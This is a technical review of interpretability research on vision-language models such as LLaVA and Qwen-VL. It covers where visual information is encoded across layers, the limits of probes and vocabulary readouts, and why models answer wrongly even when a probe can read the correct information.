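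Of the experiments discussed here, only the block-counting one used the same kind of trained probe to test for a specific property on both sides of a connector. Li and colleagues compared both sides but didn't test for specific visual details. Dan tested for such details on one side only, as did Pantazopoulos and colleagues. A fair comparison of the connectors would require the same images and the same probes, trained separately on each side of every connector.

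## Where the language model holds visual information

Inside the language model, information about a car's colour may be in the visual tokens that cover the car, in the states at the question's words, or in the state at the last position. Its form can also change from layer to layer, so studies that use different methods to read it out often find the same information at different depths.

### Trained probes and the vocabulary readout

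Probes trained separately at each layer can detect the colour even if it lies along one direction at layer 5 and another at layer 20. The vocabulary readout uses the output layer's weights at every layer, so it detects the colour only where those weights already map the hidden state to the word "yellow".

To apply the readout, a researcher takes the hidden state h(i, l) at position i and layer l, skips all the remaining layers, and multiplies the state by the output matrix W_U, which has one column for each vocabulary entry:

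scores(i, l) = h(i, l) · W_U

Most implementations first normalise the state, as the model does before its output. Repeating this for every layer and position gives a grid of top-scoring words. At the last layer and position, the top word is the model's actual prediction.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. At layer 10, the first number is 1 for a yellow car and −1 for any other, and the second is always 0. The output layer uses the second number as its score for "yellow". Layer 20 copies the first number into the second. A trained linear probe can tell whether the car is yellow at both layers, but applying the output layer to the hidden state doesn't reveal this until layer 20.

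*PatchLens* (2026) warns that the readout can mislead in both directions. Later layers may overwrite the word that ranks first at layer 10, and information that the model relies on may never rank first at all. (VELens, a rank-based readout, does not need the word to come first.)

### Words at the visual positions

There was little reason to expect the readout to work on visual tokens. Language models learn to predict the next word at text positions, but LLaVA's training doesn't include this task at visual positions. The connector's output also makes no sense when decoded as words.

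Neo and colleagues applied the readout to LLaVA-1.5 with 170 photographs, each containing an object about half as wide and a third as high as the image. In the best layer for each photograph, the top word was the object's class name at 23.7% of the positions covering the object. The best layer was on average 25.7 out of 33, counting the input as a layer. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the same test on 253 photographs gave only 6.5%, with an average best layer of 25.1 out of 29.

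Choosing the best layer for each photograph raises these percentages. Requiring the class name lowers them, because the top word was often more specific than the class name. Some positions on a patterned sweater gave "cross" and "diam", which is probably the start of "diamond". In one photograph, the readout gave the words for "year" and "month" in Chinese and Korean.

A readable word can also be irrelevant to the answer. Numbers that seemed to count the objects in a photograph sometimes appeared at background positions. When Neo and colleagues replaced the visual tokens at those positions with an average token, the model's description did not change, and the numbers still appeared in the readout. They suspect that the language model generated these numbers itself.

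Krojer and colleagues argue that the vocabulary readout underestimates how interpretable visual tokens are. With their reader, LatentLens, 60% to 85% of visual tokens were interpretable across all layers of most models they tested. When they compared the tokens with the language model's input word vectors instead, 34% to 62% were interpretable in models built on OLMo, but less than 20% in models built on Qwen2. Applying a trained correction at each layer before the vocabulary readout did not help. The late peak in LLaVA therefore shows when visual tokens take on the output layer's format, and they may carry recognisable content much earlier.

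### Removing the object's tokens

Neo and colleagues replaced the tokens of small objects, then asked whether the object was there, asked for a description of the image, and asked open questions such as "What is on the bed?". The table gives the percentage of LLaVA-1.5's initially correct answers that became wrong.

| Tokens replaced (average number) | Description | Yes or no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
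| Object only (13) | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and immediate neighbours (33) | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Highest attributions (40) | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random (40) | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Unusually large vectors (3) | 5% | 0% | 3% |

The effects were large only when the neighbouring tokens were replaced too, probably because the encoder had spread some of the object's information to them. Replacing random tokens had almost no effect, so the number of tokens replaced does not explain the damage. The last row shows little sign that the model instead relies on a few background tokens that summarise the whole image.

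These percentages may come from few images. Neo and colleagues describe a filtered set of 4,318 images, but the LLaVA-1.5 results for descriptions and yes-or-no questions are all multiples of 1/39 or 1/41, as they would be if the tests used about 40 images. A second model, LLaVA-Phi, showed the same pattern, and replacing the object and its neighbours changed 86% of its yes-or-no answers.

Information about an object moves from the object's tokens to other positions. When Neo and colleagues blocked attention from the object's tokens to the last position, accuracy fell most when the block was in the middle-to-late layers. Some of the visual information also passes through the question's tokens. According to *What's in the Image?* (2024), models still gave descriptive responses when the generated words could not attend to the image and had to rely on those tokens.

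### The last token under changed questions

Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the breed of dog in a photograph from the last token's state. For every training image, the model received the same "anchor" question, which asked whether the image showed an animal and required a yes or no answer.

They then tested the probes, without retraining, on new photographs and changed questions.

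| Change | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "show" becomes "feature" | Yes |
| Concept | "animal" becomes "plane" | No |
| Answer format | "yes or no" becomes "1 or 0" | 1 |

They kept only cases where the model gave the expected answer to both questions, so wrong answers to the new question could not explain a drop in probe accuracy.

In the first four of LLaVA-1.5's 32 layers, changes in wording or concept made little difference to the probes' accuracy. In the middle layers, even small changes in wording reduced accuracy. Replacing "show" with "feature" reduced it by about 40% at layer 13. From about layer 14, accuracy recovered for changes in wording but stayed low for changes in concept. When only the answer format changed, accuracy rose from layer 12 to layer 15 and then fell.

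Yu and Lee infer four stages from this. Layers 1 to 4 bring in visual information, layers 5 to 11 (also given as 5 to 13) combine it with the question's wording, layers 12 to 15 determine the answer, and the remaining layers put the answer into the required format. LLaVA-Next, which uses a different language model and more visual tokens, had nearly the same profile. In Qwen2-VL, which has 28 layers, the first stage lasted only one layer, the second ran from layer 2 to 10, the third from 10 to 20, and the last from 21 to 28.

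A drop in accuracy does not mean that the breed has become less readable. Suppose that changing a word in the question adds the same vector c to every state. The probe's scores change from W h + b to

W (h + c) + b = W h + b + W c

The breeds are as separable as before, but the constant W c may bias the probe toward the same breed in every photograph. Refitting b alone would restore the accuracy. The experiment therefore shows at which layers a change in the question alters the state. Probes trained separately on each question would show whether the breed could still be decoded.

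The stage names also imply more than the probes measured. The rise at layers 12 to 15 is consistent with the model having an answer that does not yet depend on its format, but the probes predict breeds, not answers. Yu and Lee attribute Qwen2-VL's different profile to its language model's architecture, because LLaVA-Next kept LLaVA-1.5's profile despite different training data. However, Qwen2-VL also processes images differently, so comparing the three models cannot isolate the cause.

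### Segmentation and matching from value vectors

Probing the value vectors at visual positions tests what image information later positions can get through attention at each layer. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) did this for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*. They describe LLaVA-OneVision-7B in the most detail. It has 28 layers with four sets of value vectors in each, giving 112 sets to test.

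The researchers used six tasks that depend on visual detail. Four were segmentation tasks, which require marking the region an object occupies, and two were correspondence tasks, which require finding the same point or object in another image. Only the first task involved training a probe, a linear classifier that learned from five examples. For the others, the researchers compared vectors directly. For example, to find the region for a class name, they selected the image positions whose value vectors had the highest dot product with a vector for the name.

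The table compares the best set of value vectors with the connector's output and with SigLIP, the encoder that LLaVA-OneVision's encoder was developed from. Higher scores are better, but the scales differ between rows.

| Task | Connector's output | Best value vectors | Original SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment an object, given five examples | 24.2 | 26.2 | 27.3 |
| Segment a similar object across images | 58.4 | 61.6 | 62.0 |
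| Segment the region for a class name | 51.1 | 54.6 | 59.1 |
| Segment the region for a phrase | 59.6 | 64.8 | 61.7 |
| Match points between two images | 36.9 | 46.1 | 41.6 |
| Follow an object through a video | 57.4 | 65.8 | 59.8 |

The best value vectors did better than the connector's output on every task. They cannot contain more information about the image than the language model received, so its layers must have made some of that information easier to use. The comparison favours the value vectors, though, because it takes the best of 112 sets for each task and only one set from the connector. This selection could explain some of the smaller differences.

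The original SigLIP did better than the connector's output on all six tasks and better than the best value vectors on three. Liu and colleagues conclude that the encoder lost visual information during multimodal training. But they measured the trained encoder's vectors after they had passed through the connector, while the original encoder had no connector, so the connector may have caused some of the difference.

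Average segmentation performance rose until layers 14 and 15, then fell steeply. Correspondence improved sharply between layers 7 and 10 and declined afterwards. The segmentation tasks did not all follow the average. The first two in the table started high, dipped over the first ten layers and recovered by about layer 17. So the depth at which a model "holds" visual detail depends on the detail, even when the position and the kind of vector stay the same.

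The contents of the visual tokens also depend on any text that comes before the image. For night-time photographs of highways, a correct description of the time and place before the image raised the segmentation score from 63.4 to 68.2, while an incorrect one lowered it to 62.1. Studies that put the question first therefore probe different visual states from those that put the image first.

Liu and colleagues also examined the keys, which determine how much attention each visual token receives. Across 1,000 photographs, the keys hardly varied in 20 of the 32 sets in the first eight layers, 8 of the 40 in the next ten and 14 of the 40 in the last ten. They then prevented text positions from reading the image through the nearly constant keys in the last ten layers. On POPE, which tests whether models report objects that are not there, the score rose from 78.1 to 81.2 in LLaVA-OneVision and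 from 87.9 to 89.2 in Qwen2.5-VL. Doing the same in the early layers lowered the scores by 13 and 19 points.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the model mostly retrieves artefacts through these late keys. The gains show that this route hurts performance on POPE more than it helps, but they don't show what the corresponding value vectors contain.

### Accounts of the middle layers

In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) applied a trained probe and the vocabulary readout to the same last-token states. On multiple-choice questions about images, the probe roughly matched the full model's accuracy by about layer 14 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 16 in InternVL2-8B and layer 20 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B. The readout improved only in later layers. As in the two-number example, the correct answer was linearly decodable before it was in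 the form the output layer uses.

In a second test, Palacios and colleagues gave the models ten-way classification questions and shuffled the options, so that "dog" might be A for one photograph and B for the next. They measured what share of each state's nearest neighbours belonged to the same class. In LLaVA-1.5, this share peaked at 0.9 at layer 12, then fell below 0.4 in later layers as the states regrouped by answer letter.

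To compare images with text, they replaced each image with a caption and recorded the last-token state for both versions of the prompt. For each of N image prompts, they found the nearest neighbour among the other image prompts and looked up that neighbour's rank rᵢ among the caption prompts:

Δ = (2 / N²) Σᵢ rᵢ

A value near 0 means the two sets of states have similar neighbourhoods, and a value near 1 means they are unrelated. After visual instruction training, the states for images and captions were most alike in the middle layers, about 6 to 13 in LLaVA-1.5.

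Palacios and colleagues also tested whether these layers affect the answers. They copied the visual tokens unchanged past the first six layers and prevented text positions from attending to them there. Average performance stayed above 90%, on a scale where 0% is the model without the image. With text-only prompts, skipping a few early layers reduced performance to near-random levels. In LLaVA-1.5, skipping the image reduced performance most around layer 8.

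When Palacios and colleagues trained only the middle layers (6 to 16) of LLaVA-1.5's language model, it reached 98.9% of the performance of full training. When they trained all the other layers instead, it reached 93.7%. The middle layers are therefore the better place to adapt the model, but it can also learn to use images through the other layers.

Several of these measurements concern the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, so their layer numbers are comparable.

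| Measurement | Position | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping the image does most damage | Visual tokens | Around 8 |
| Nearest neighbours most often share a class | Last token | 12 |
| Breed probes recover under a new answer format | Last token | 12 to 15 |
| Trained probe approximately matches the model's accuracy | Last token | About 14 |
| Readout most often gives the object's name | Visual tokens | About 26 |

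The three results for the last token agree closely, although they come from two research groups using different methods. They indicate that the last token holds the information needed for an answer before the middle of the network. Theodoridis and colleagues' probes of six other models for the truck's blinkers also improved abruptly in the middle layers. The much later figure for object names is compatible with this, because it comes from a fixed reader at different positions.

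Yu and Lee assign visual grounding to LLaVA-1.5's first four layers, but Palacios and colleagues found that removing the image from the first six had little effect. These findings can both be correct if the last token picks up visual information early and the model can obtain it again later. In that case, "grounding" would mean that a probe can read visual information in those layers, not that the model needs it there.

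Studies also disagree about where in the model visual tokens become similar to text. Palacios and colleagues cite earlier studies that place this in the early, middle or late layers, and Krojer and colleagues find interpretable visual tokens at every layer. Much of the disagreement may come from the methods used to read the tokens, since similarity to captions, to input words and to output words are different properties.

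### The closer object and the answer letter

One description of the correct answer can be easy to decode at a position where another is not. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) asked models which of two objects was closer to the camera, with the objects labelled A and B in random order. One probe on the last token's state predicted the correct letter, and another predicted which object was closer, regardless of its letter.

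On rendered scenes, the letter probe's accuracy rose sharply around the middle layers and peaked at 91.3% in a Qwen model and 85.3% in a LLaVA-OneVision model. The object probe generally stayed near chance. On real photographs, the letter was harder to decode, and accuracy peaked at 75.3% and 67.2%, respectively.

This is the two-bit problem from earlier. Let s record whether the first object is closer, and let o record whether the first object is option A. The correct letter is A when s and o are equal and B otherwise. Since o is random, the letter alone gives no information about s. Even if the last token's state contained both the letter and o, a linear probe could not combine them to recover s. So a probe's near-chance accuracy at identifying the closer object doesn't show that the state lacks this information.

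The target may also be poorly defined at that position, because "first object" and "second object" are dataset labels that may not correspond to anything in the model's input, such as the left and right sides of the picture. If they don't, no probe on the last token could learn them.

Zou and Marttinen averaged the visual tokens covering each object and trained a probe on the difference between the two averages, c₁ − c₂, where the order of subtraction indicates which object is first. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this probe was at least 97.3% accurate at every layer on rendered scenes and 82.9% to 91.7% accurate on photographs. On photographs, its accuracy peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the last layer.

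Dan's depth probes could have relied on height in the picture, since distant objects appeared higher. Zou and Marttinen trained theirs on scenes where neither height nor apparent size predicted which object was closer. They also tested photographs where the closer object was higher in the picture. When they replaced these with a grey image but kept the object positions, accuracy fell from 82.6% to 40.3%, so the probe depended on the image.

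When the rendered scenes had the closer object higher in the picture, the direction found by the probe gave the correct order in 99.0% of cases, but Qwen3-VL-8B answered only 42.8% correctly. Zou and Marttinen then strengthened the signal by adding a vector along that direction to one object's tokens and subtracting it from the other's, which raised accuracy to 71.4%. They chose which object received the addition from the sign of the signal, without using the correct answer. Adding the same direction at the last token, where the answer letter can be decoded, raised accuracy only to 47.6%.

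The benefit was much smaller on photographs, where accuracy rose from 75.0% to 80.6%. The intervention reduced accuracy on photographs in two Gemma-4 models, although depth was also readable in the model that Zou and Marttinen probed more closely.

### Vectors trained to carry visual information

Some models generate extra vectors between the image and the answer, a method called latent visual reasoning. The model feeds each vector back into itself as the next input, as it would a word. Training pulls each vector hₜ towards the visual representation vₜ of a relevant part of the image:

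loss = next-token loss + 0.1 · mean squared error(hₜ, vₜ)

Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, tested how well the answer can be decoded from these vectors, using five versions of the method, all built on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They trained linear probes to predict the correct letter for 191 four-option questions about details in cluttered scenes. The probes were only 32.5% to 41.9% accurate at the last latent vector, compared with 48.7% to 69.1% at the state from which the model produces its answer.

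A was the correct answer to 71 of the 191 questions, so always guessing A would score 37%, compared with the 25% that the paper gives as chance accuracy. Four of the five probes on latent vectors scored lower than this 37% baseline. Probes on the average state over the question's tokens did better, scoring 43.9% to 62.2%. This average may combine clues in the question's wording with visual information that reached the question's tokens from the image.

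With so few questions, accuracy and log-loss can lead to different conclusions about a probe. The answer-state probe for one version was 66.0% accurate, but its log-loss was higher than the entropy of the labels, so its lower bound on mutual information is zero. Its wrong predictions were probably overconfident, since each state has 2,048 numbers and each probe had only about 150 training examples.

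Zhang and colleagues also set the latent vectors to zero, added noise to them, or replaced them with vectors from another question. None of these changes moved accuracy by more than about four percentage points, and for one version every change improved it. The weak probe results are therefore not just due to linear probes missing information that the model uses heavily.

The versions whose latent vectors best matched their visual targets were the least accurate. The version with the closest match had a cosine similarity of 0.777 and 57.1% accuracy, compared with 0.555 and 70.2% for the standard version. Across the five versions, the correlation between similarity and accuracy was −0.94. Five versions of one model are too few to estimate the strength of this relationship, but they show that a close match to a visual target does not guarantee a useful vector. Zhang and colleagues suggest that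 the extra loss changes the language model through its shared parameters, so training can affect the answers even when the latent vectors contribute little.

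## Wrong answers despite readable information

A probe can sometimes read the correct answer from a model's hidden states even though the model answers wrongly. This may not mean that the model failed to use information it had, because the probe learns from labelled examples while the model is given only the question, so the comparison is rarely even. Theodoridis and colleagues concluded that the model did have the information about the truck's blinkers and failed to use it, and they called such cases cognitive failures. Other researchers have made the same comparison for dog breeds, colours, counts and diagrams.

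### Image classification

*Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (2024) reports that LLaVA and similar models are much worse than CLIP at classifying photographs, even though they often contain CLIP's image encoder and have many more parameters. The paper attributes this mainly to training data. The models' internal states encode the information needed for classification, but the models can decode it effectively only after enough training. Accuracy on a class correlated strongly with how often the class appeared in training, and with enough data the models matched the best classifiers.

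Veikherman and colleagues summarise *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) as reporting that information easily recovered from the encoder's intermediate layers may not influence the model's predictions. This result alone does not show that language models failed to use the information, because many receive only the output of a late encoder layer, and the information may not have reached them in the same form.

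### Probes on the encoder, connector and language model

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the outputs of the encoder, the connector and the language model to find out where the gap arises. They averaged the vectors at each stage before probing. They also asked the model the same question in words, with the possible answers listed. The table gives percentages for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

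| Task | Chance | Encoder probe | Connector probe | Language model probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 6.6 | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 90.2 |
| Dog breeds | 6.6 | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 |
| Bird species | 6.6 | 92.2 | 87.3 | 34.1 | 34.6 |
| Counting one to four objects | 25 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Spatial relation | 25 | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |

If the probe and the model were tested on the same photographs, the encoder probe was right and the model wrong on at least 72% of the dogs. The connector accounts for little of this, since the probe's accuracy was only about three points lower after the connector than before it.

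The probe on the language model's output had the same kind of labelled training as the other two but identified only 25.9% of the breeds, so labelled training is not enough to recover the breed at that stage. But the output vectors may mostly reflect the answer the model is about to give, which would explain why the probe and the answer have identical scores for counting. In that case, the probe adds little information beyond the answer itself and cannot locate the layer where the breed becomes unreadable.

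InstructBLIP was an exception. A probe on its language model's output recognised 95.0% of everyday objects in one dataset, while the model's written answers were right for 70.0%. Chandhok and colleagues suggest that the model encodes the answer but cannot express it in text, and that better instruction training would help.

They attribute the errors on dog breeds to the training data, as the 2024 paper did for classification in general. Only 0.17% of LLaVA's 665,000 fine-tuning examples concern dog breeds. They also cite earlier evidence that language models can classify fine-grained categories from text, which makes a lack of knowledge about breeds a less likely cause. A larger language model only partly helped. In LLaVA-NeXT, going from 7 to 34 billion parameters raised accuracy on dogs from 31.0% to 49.4%, while the connector probe stayed at about 87%.

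On spatial relations, by contrast, the model's answers are more accurate than the probes on the encoder. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder loses the arrangement of the objects and that LLaVA-1.5's language model makes up for some of this loss. However, the language model can learn the arrangement only from the encoder's output. The 13-billion-parameter version answered 74.0% of the questions correctly, while Vicuna, a language model without access to the images, answered 25.6% correctly. The encoder's output must therefore contain much more information about the arrangement than the probe's 50.5% accuracy suggests.

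The probe may have scored 50% because it was not given the question, which identifies the object to locate and the object to compare it with. A probe that can detect whether two objects are side by side or one above the other, but has no information about which of them the question is about, will be right half the time. The encoder probes for every model in the study scored between 47.0% and 50.5%. Averaging the patches would also have removed information about position.

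### Defining and detecting unused evidence

A comparison of average accuracies doesn't show what share of a model's errors come from unused information. Veikherman and colleagues define this share directly. For an image and question X, let φ be 1 if the model's representations contain enough evidence for the correct answer and 0 if they do not. An error with φ = 1 is a visual-utilisation failure, and an error with φ = 0 is a visual-representation failure. The utilisation failure rate is

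μ = P(φ = 1 | the answer is wrong)

Nobody can observe φ, so they estimate μ as the share of errors in which a probe detects evidence for the correct answer.

LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer questions about the colour, material or shape of a named object in photographs that contain more than 17 objects on average. Each prompt lists the permitted answers, such as eleven colours, in random order.

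Their probe, VELens, applies the vocabulary readout at every layer to the visual tokens inside the object's annotated box. It compares the rank of the target word with the ranks of the competing answers. For token i at layer l, the score is

s(i, l) = share of competing words that rank below the target word

Suppose "yellow" ranks 400th in the whole vocabulary, "blue" 150th, "red" 2,000th and "green" 9,000th. "Yellow" ranks above two of its three competitors, so its score is 0.67, even though none of these words is near the top. The actual method also tries variants with capitals and spaces, and uses the best-ranked one. VELens averages the scores over the tokens in the box to get one score per layer. A logistic regression then predicts from these layer scores whether the evidence for "yellow" is present. It is trained on objects that annotators marked as having or lacking a given attribute.

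A second probe tests whether the model has located the object. Attention from the object's name to the box worked better for this than word ranks, with an AUC of 1.00 against 0.90 in LLaVA and 0.96 against 0.81 in Qwen. Evidence counts as detected only if both probes detect it. The best combination used word ranks for the attribute and attention for the object, and had an AUC of 0.95 in LLaVA and 0.91 in Qwen.

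Ordinary linear probes detected attributes in Qwen nearly as well as VELens, but were clearly worse at detecting shape in LLaVA (0.83 against 0.91). VELens can also test for a colour that was missing from its training data, because it uses the colour's name to determine what to look for, whereas a linear probe needs labelled examples of every colour.

By this method, 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's were utilisation failures.

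### Bounds for an imperfect probe

The AUC measures the probe's performance across test objects, but the estimate applies that AUC only to errors, where the images may be harder. Veikherman and colleagues therefore derive bounds from two altered versions of each image, neither of which should change the correct answer. One has noise added inside the object's box to weaken the evidence, and the other has everything outside the box blurred to emphasise the object.

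The bounds assume that when evidence is truly absent, the probe fails to detect it at least as often as in the noisy images. They also assume that when evidence is truly present, the probe detects it at least as often as in the emphasised images.

Let d be the detection rate among the errors, d₊ the detection rate after emphasis, and m₋ the share of errors in which the probe detects nothing after the noise. Errors without evidence make up a share 1 − μ of all errors, and the probe detects nothing in at least m₋ of them. Hence 1 − d ≥ m₋(1 − μ). By the same reasoning, d ≥ d₊μ. Rearranging gives

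1 − (1 − d) / m₋ ≤ μ ≤ d / d₊

All three rates must be measured on the same questions, the ones the model got wrong on the original images, even if the alteration changes which answers are wrong. For LLaVA, the reported detection rates on these questions are 86.5% without alteration and 88.8% with emphasis, so the upper bound is 86.5 / 88.8, or 97.4%. This bound excludes very little, and Veikherman and colleagues acknowledge that stronger emphasis would make it more useful.

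The detection rate is 86.5% here but 84.4% in the headline estimate, although both rates are for LLaVA's errors on unaltered images. The paper does not explain the difference, but one figure may come from the validation images and the other from the test images. With 84.4%, the upper bound would be 95.0%.

The lower bounds matter more: 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. If LLaVA's bound goes with the headline estimate, we can work backwards to find m₋:

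m₋ = (1 − 0.844) / (1 − 0.775) ≈ 0.69

The bound thus allows for the probe to report evidence wrongly in up to 31% of the errors where there is none.

Real false alarms could be more common than that. In a dim photograph of a banana, the visual tokens might represent the fruit but not its colour, and the readout could still favour "yellow" because bananas usually are yellow. The noisy images may understate how often this happens, because noise obscures the banana as well as its colour. But even if the probe raised a false alarm in half of the LLaVA errors where the visual tokens lacked the evidence, at least 69% of all LLaVA's errors would still be utilisation failures.

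### Directing attention to the object

If the evidence is present but the model doesn't use it, increasing attention to the object should correct some errors. Veikherman and colleagues increased attention from the text tokens to the visual tokens in the object's box, in every layer and attention head. They added 2 to each of these attention scores before the softmax, which multiplies the weight of those visual tokens relative to the other tokens by about 7.4. This made 4.7% of the previously correct answers wrong.

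The change corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had detected evidence and 12% of those in which it had not. This difference supports the diagnosis, but it could also arise if large, clear objects are easier for the probe to read and for the model to get right on a second attempt. The corrections without detected evidence suggest that the probe misses some evidence, or that some of the altered answers were correct by luck. About three quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained, so insufficient attention to the object is at most part of the explanation.

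### Arrows in diagrams

*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* tests models on simple diagrams in which coloured arrows connect five lettered shapes. Qwen3-VL-8B named the colour of a shape correctly 95.5% of the time and the colour of an arrow 80.6% of the time. It scored close to chance (50%) on the direction of an arrow (53.9%) and on whether a two-step path connected two shapes (55.9%). The paper reports that linear probes can still read both direction and paths.

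In early tests, a probe for the colour of shape A reached 100% on some patches that contained coloured shapes, because it output the colour in the patch regardless of whether the patch belonged to shape A. To prevent this false success, the researchers added training diagrams without shape A, for which the correct output was "not present", so that the probe had to identify the shape before outputting its colour.

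The evidence for direction and paths is still much weaker than the evidence for colour. In the vision encoder, the probes for relations between shapes stayed near chance. At the question's tokens, the probe for paths exceeded chance only slightly. The layer scores for the image also use the best position in each layer, which inflates them. Each test set for a two-way property contains 200 diagrams, so the accuracy of random guessing would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, and the best of 200 independent positions would be expected to reach about 60% by luck. The researchers average over several test sets, but this does not remove the inflation because they choose the best position within each set first.

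They also replaced the states at readable positions with an average state and compared the effect with the same replacement at random positions. At a late encoder layer, replacing the readable positions lowered accuracy on shapes by 55.7 percentage points more than replacing random ones, and accuracy on arrow colour by 32.9 points more. For direction, the difference was never more than two points, but accuracy was already near chance and could hardly fall further. An appendix describes direction and paths as "poorly captured by linear probes". The study therefore shows that the model uses the colours it represents, but provides only weak evidence that direction is readable and unused.

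On flowcharts, Qwen3-VL scored 50.0% for both direction and paths. A model that always gave the same answer would get this score, whatever its internal states contained.

### Familiar counts

A model asked how many legs an ostrich has can answer "two" without using the picture. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested models on pairs of images, one normal and one edited to change the familiar count, for example by giving the ostrich a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of 197 normal images but for only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of the 138 normal images it got right, it gave the same number for the edited version.

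They trained a small nonlinear probe at each layer to predict the count, from one to nine, from the last token's state, and kept only the layers where the probe was more than 90% accurate on held-out images. When the model gave the familiar count, the probe at some intermediate layer gave the true count a probability of over 50% in 49.8% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

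In the remaining 50.2% and 37.5% of cases, there was no such strong reading, so the result does not show that most of the smaller model's failures come from not using a count it had represented. The shares of cases with a strong reading may also be too high. If the probe's training and test images contain the same kinds of edits, the probe could learn that an altered ostrich has three legs and then only need to detect the alteration.

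Zhou and colleagues also used the paired images to test whether the readable count is connected to the answer. For each pair and layer, they compared how far the edit moved the probe's scores towards the true count with how far it moved the model's own output scores. In layers 12 to 23 of the smaller model, the two shifts were only weakly related. A probe shift one standard deviation larger went with an extra output shift of 0.12, compared with 0.88 in layers 24 to 35. The true count is thus often readable well before it is closely connected to the output, and the later layers tend to favour the familiar count.

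The edit also had little effect on the output overall. On average, it raised the true count's score by 0.3 relative to the familiar count's, which multiplies the odds of the true count over the familiar one by about 1.35.

Correct answers may not depend on visual detail either. Zhou and colleagues gradually blurred the photographs in RePOPE, a test of whether objects are present in an image, until no outlines were visible. About half of the answers stayed the same throughout, and more than 90% of those were correct. A model's accuracy, like a probe's, can therefore overstate how much visual information the model uses.

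### Correct facts and invalid combinations

Some questions require the model to combine several facts. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) showed models a grid of cards, each with a cost, a weight, a colour, a type and a list of compatible cards. With eight cards, the models had to choose three that stayed within the budgets, included a required colour, met a limit on types and were all compatible with one another. Only one combination was valid, so a random guess had a 1 in 56 chance of being right.

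Gemma-3-27B identified every fact correctly when shown one card at a time, but chose a valid combination in only 19.75% of the eight-card problems. The researchers tested for the facts by asking the model directly, so the gap can't come from a probe's extra training.

Dai and colleagues asked about the facts again with the full grid in view, because reading a whole grid might be harder than reading a single card. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered every question correctly for 362 of 400 grids, yet found the valid combination for only 5.8% of those 362. Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked out the right three cards 97.5% of the time when the prompt described each of them, but succeeded only 12.25% of the time when it had to choose the cards itself, so locating the cards was not its main obstacle.

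Much of the difficulty isn't visual. When Gemma-3-27B received the facts as text, its success rate rose only to 33.5%. Adding up costs and checking compatibility were harder for the models than matching colours and types.

Linear probes on the last token's state could partly predict which cards belonged to the solution, with an AUC of 0.685 to 0.729 across four models. The probes may have learned only that cheap cards are more likely to belong. Dai and colleagues caution that separate predictions for each card need not add up to a valid combination, and they do not claim that the model has solved the problem internally. This failure differs from the one with the ostrich's legs. The visual tokens may contain every fact the model needs, but it still has to compute the answer from them, and there is no good evidence that it did.

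### Unequal supervision

A trained probe learns what the labels mean from its training examples, while the model has to work this out from the prompt. In the diagram study, the answer choices for the direction of the edge between nodes A and B are "forward" and "backward". The prompt does not specify that an arrow from A to B counts as forward, so the model had to guess.

Colour names cause a similar problem. Veikherman and colleagues merged the dataset's detailed labels into eleven colours, so that "rust colored" became orange, "silver" became gray and "beige" became white. A model that calls a rust-coloured roof brown is therefore marked wrong. The attribute probe was trained on the same merged labels, so it could detect "orange" in the roof, and the case would count as a utilisation failure. Some of the 84.4% may be disagreements about colour names.

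The probe also received the object's box, while the model had to find the object among many others. Veikherman and colleagues left out images in which two objects of the same kind had different attributes, so the question was usually unambiguous. They count a failure to locate the object as a utilisation failure, so by their definition the box is not an unfair advantage. However, the rate then includes failures to find the object as well as failures to use a colour that the model has already found.

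Three of these studies reduced the problem of the fixed set of answers by listing the options in the prompt, and Zhou and colleagues did so by asking for a single number. But a model, unlike a probe, can still fail to follow the instructions. BLIP-2, which had no instruction training, scored exactly chance (25%) on Chandhok and colleagues' counting task, although a probe on its connector scored 95.3%.

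Researchers have several replies to the objection that the probe learned the task by itself. Chandhok and colleagues trained control probes on shuffled labels. Veikherman and colleagues found that VELens still performed well with only a few dozen labelled examples per class, and that it outperformed the alternatives at detecting attribute values it had never trained on. In that last test, the probe had no labelled examples of the colour it had to detect, but it had learned from other colours how much weight to give each layer.

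| Study | What its design rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chandhok and colleagues | That labelled training alone makes the breed readable at every stage | The layer at which the breed becomes unreadable |
| Veikherman and colleagues | That the model did not know the permitted answers | Whether it disagreed with the annotators or chose the wrong object |
| *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* | That the colour probe merely reported the colour in a patch | Whether direction is readable beyond lucky positions |
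| Zhou and colleagues | That the true count never reaches the last token in a readable form | Whether the probe counts or only detects edits |
| Dai and colleagues | That the model cannot read the facts from the grid | Whether it has all the facts available while choosing |

### Readable in an unusable form

Even a fair probe can find information that the rest of the model cannot use. Suppose a visual token's state contains two numbers, a and b, and b records the breed of a dog. A probe can read b perfectly, but if the value vectors in the later attention heads depend only on a, no information about the breed will reach the last token unless a feed-forward step first copies it from b to a. It would be true that the model failed to use the breed, but more attention to the dog would not help. Chandhok and colleagues suspect this kind of mismatch because the connector's output does not align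 well with the language model's representations of fine-grained classes.

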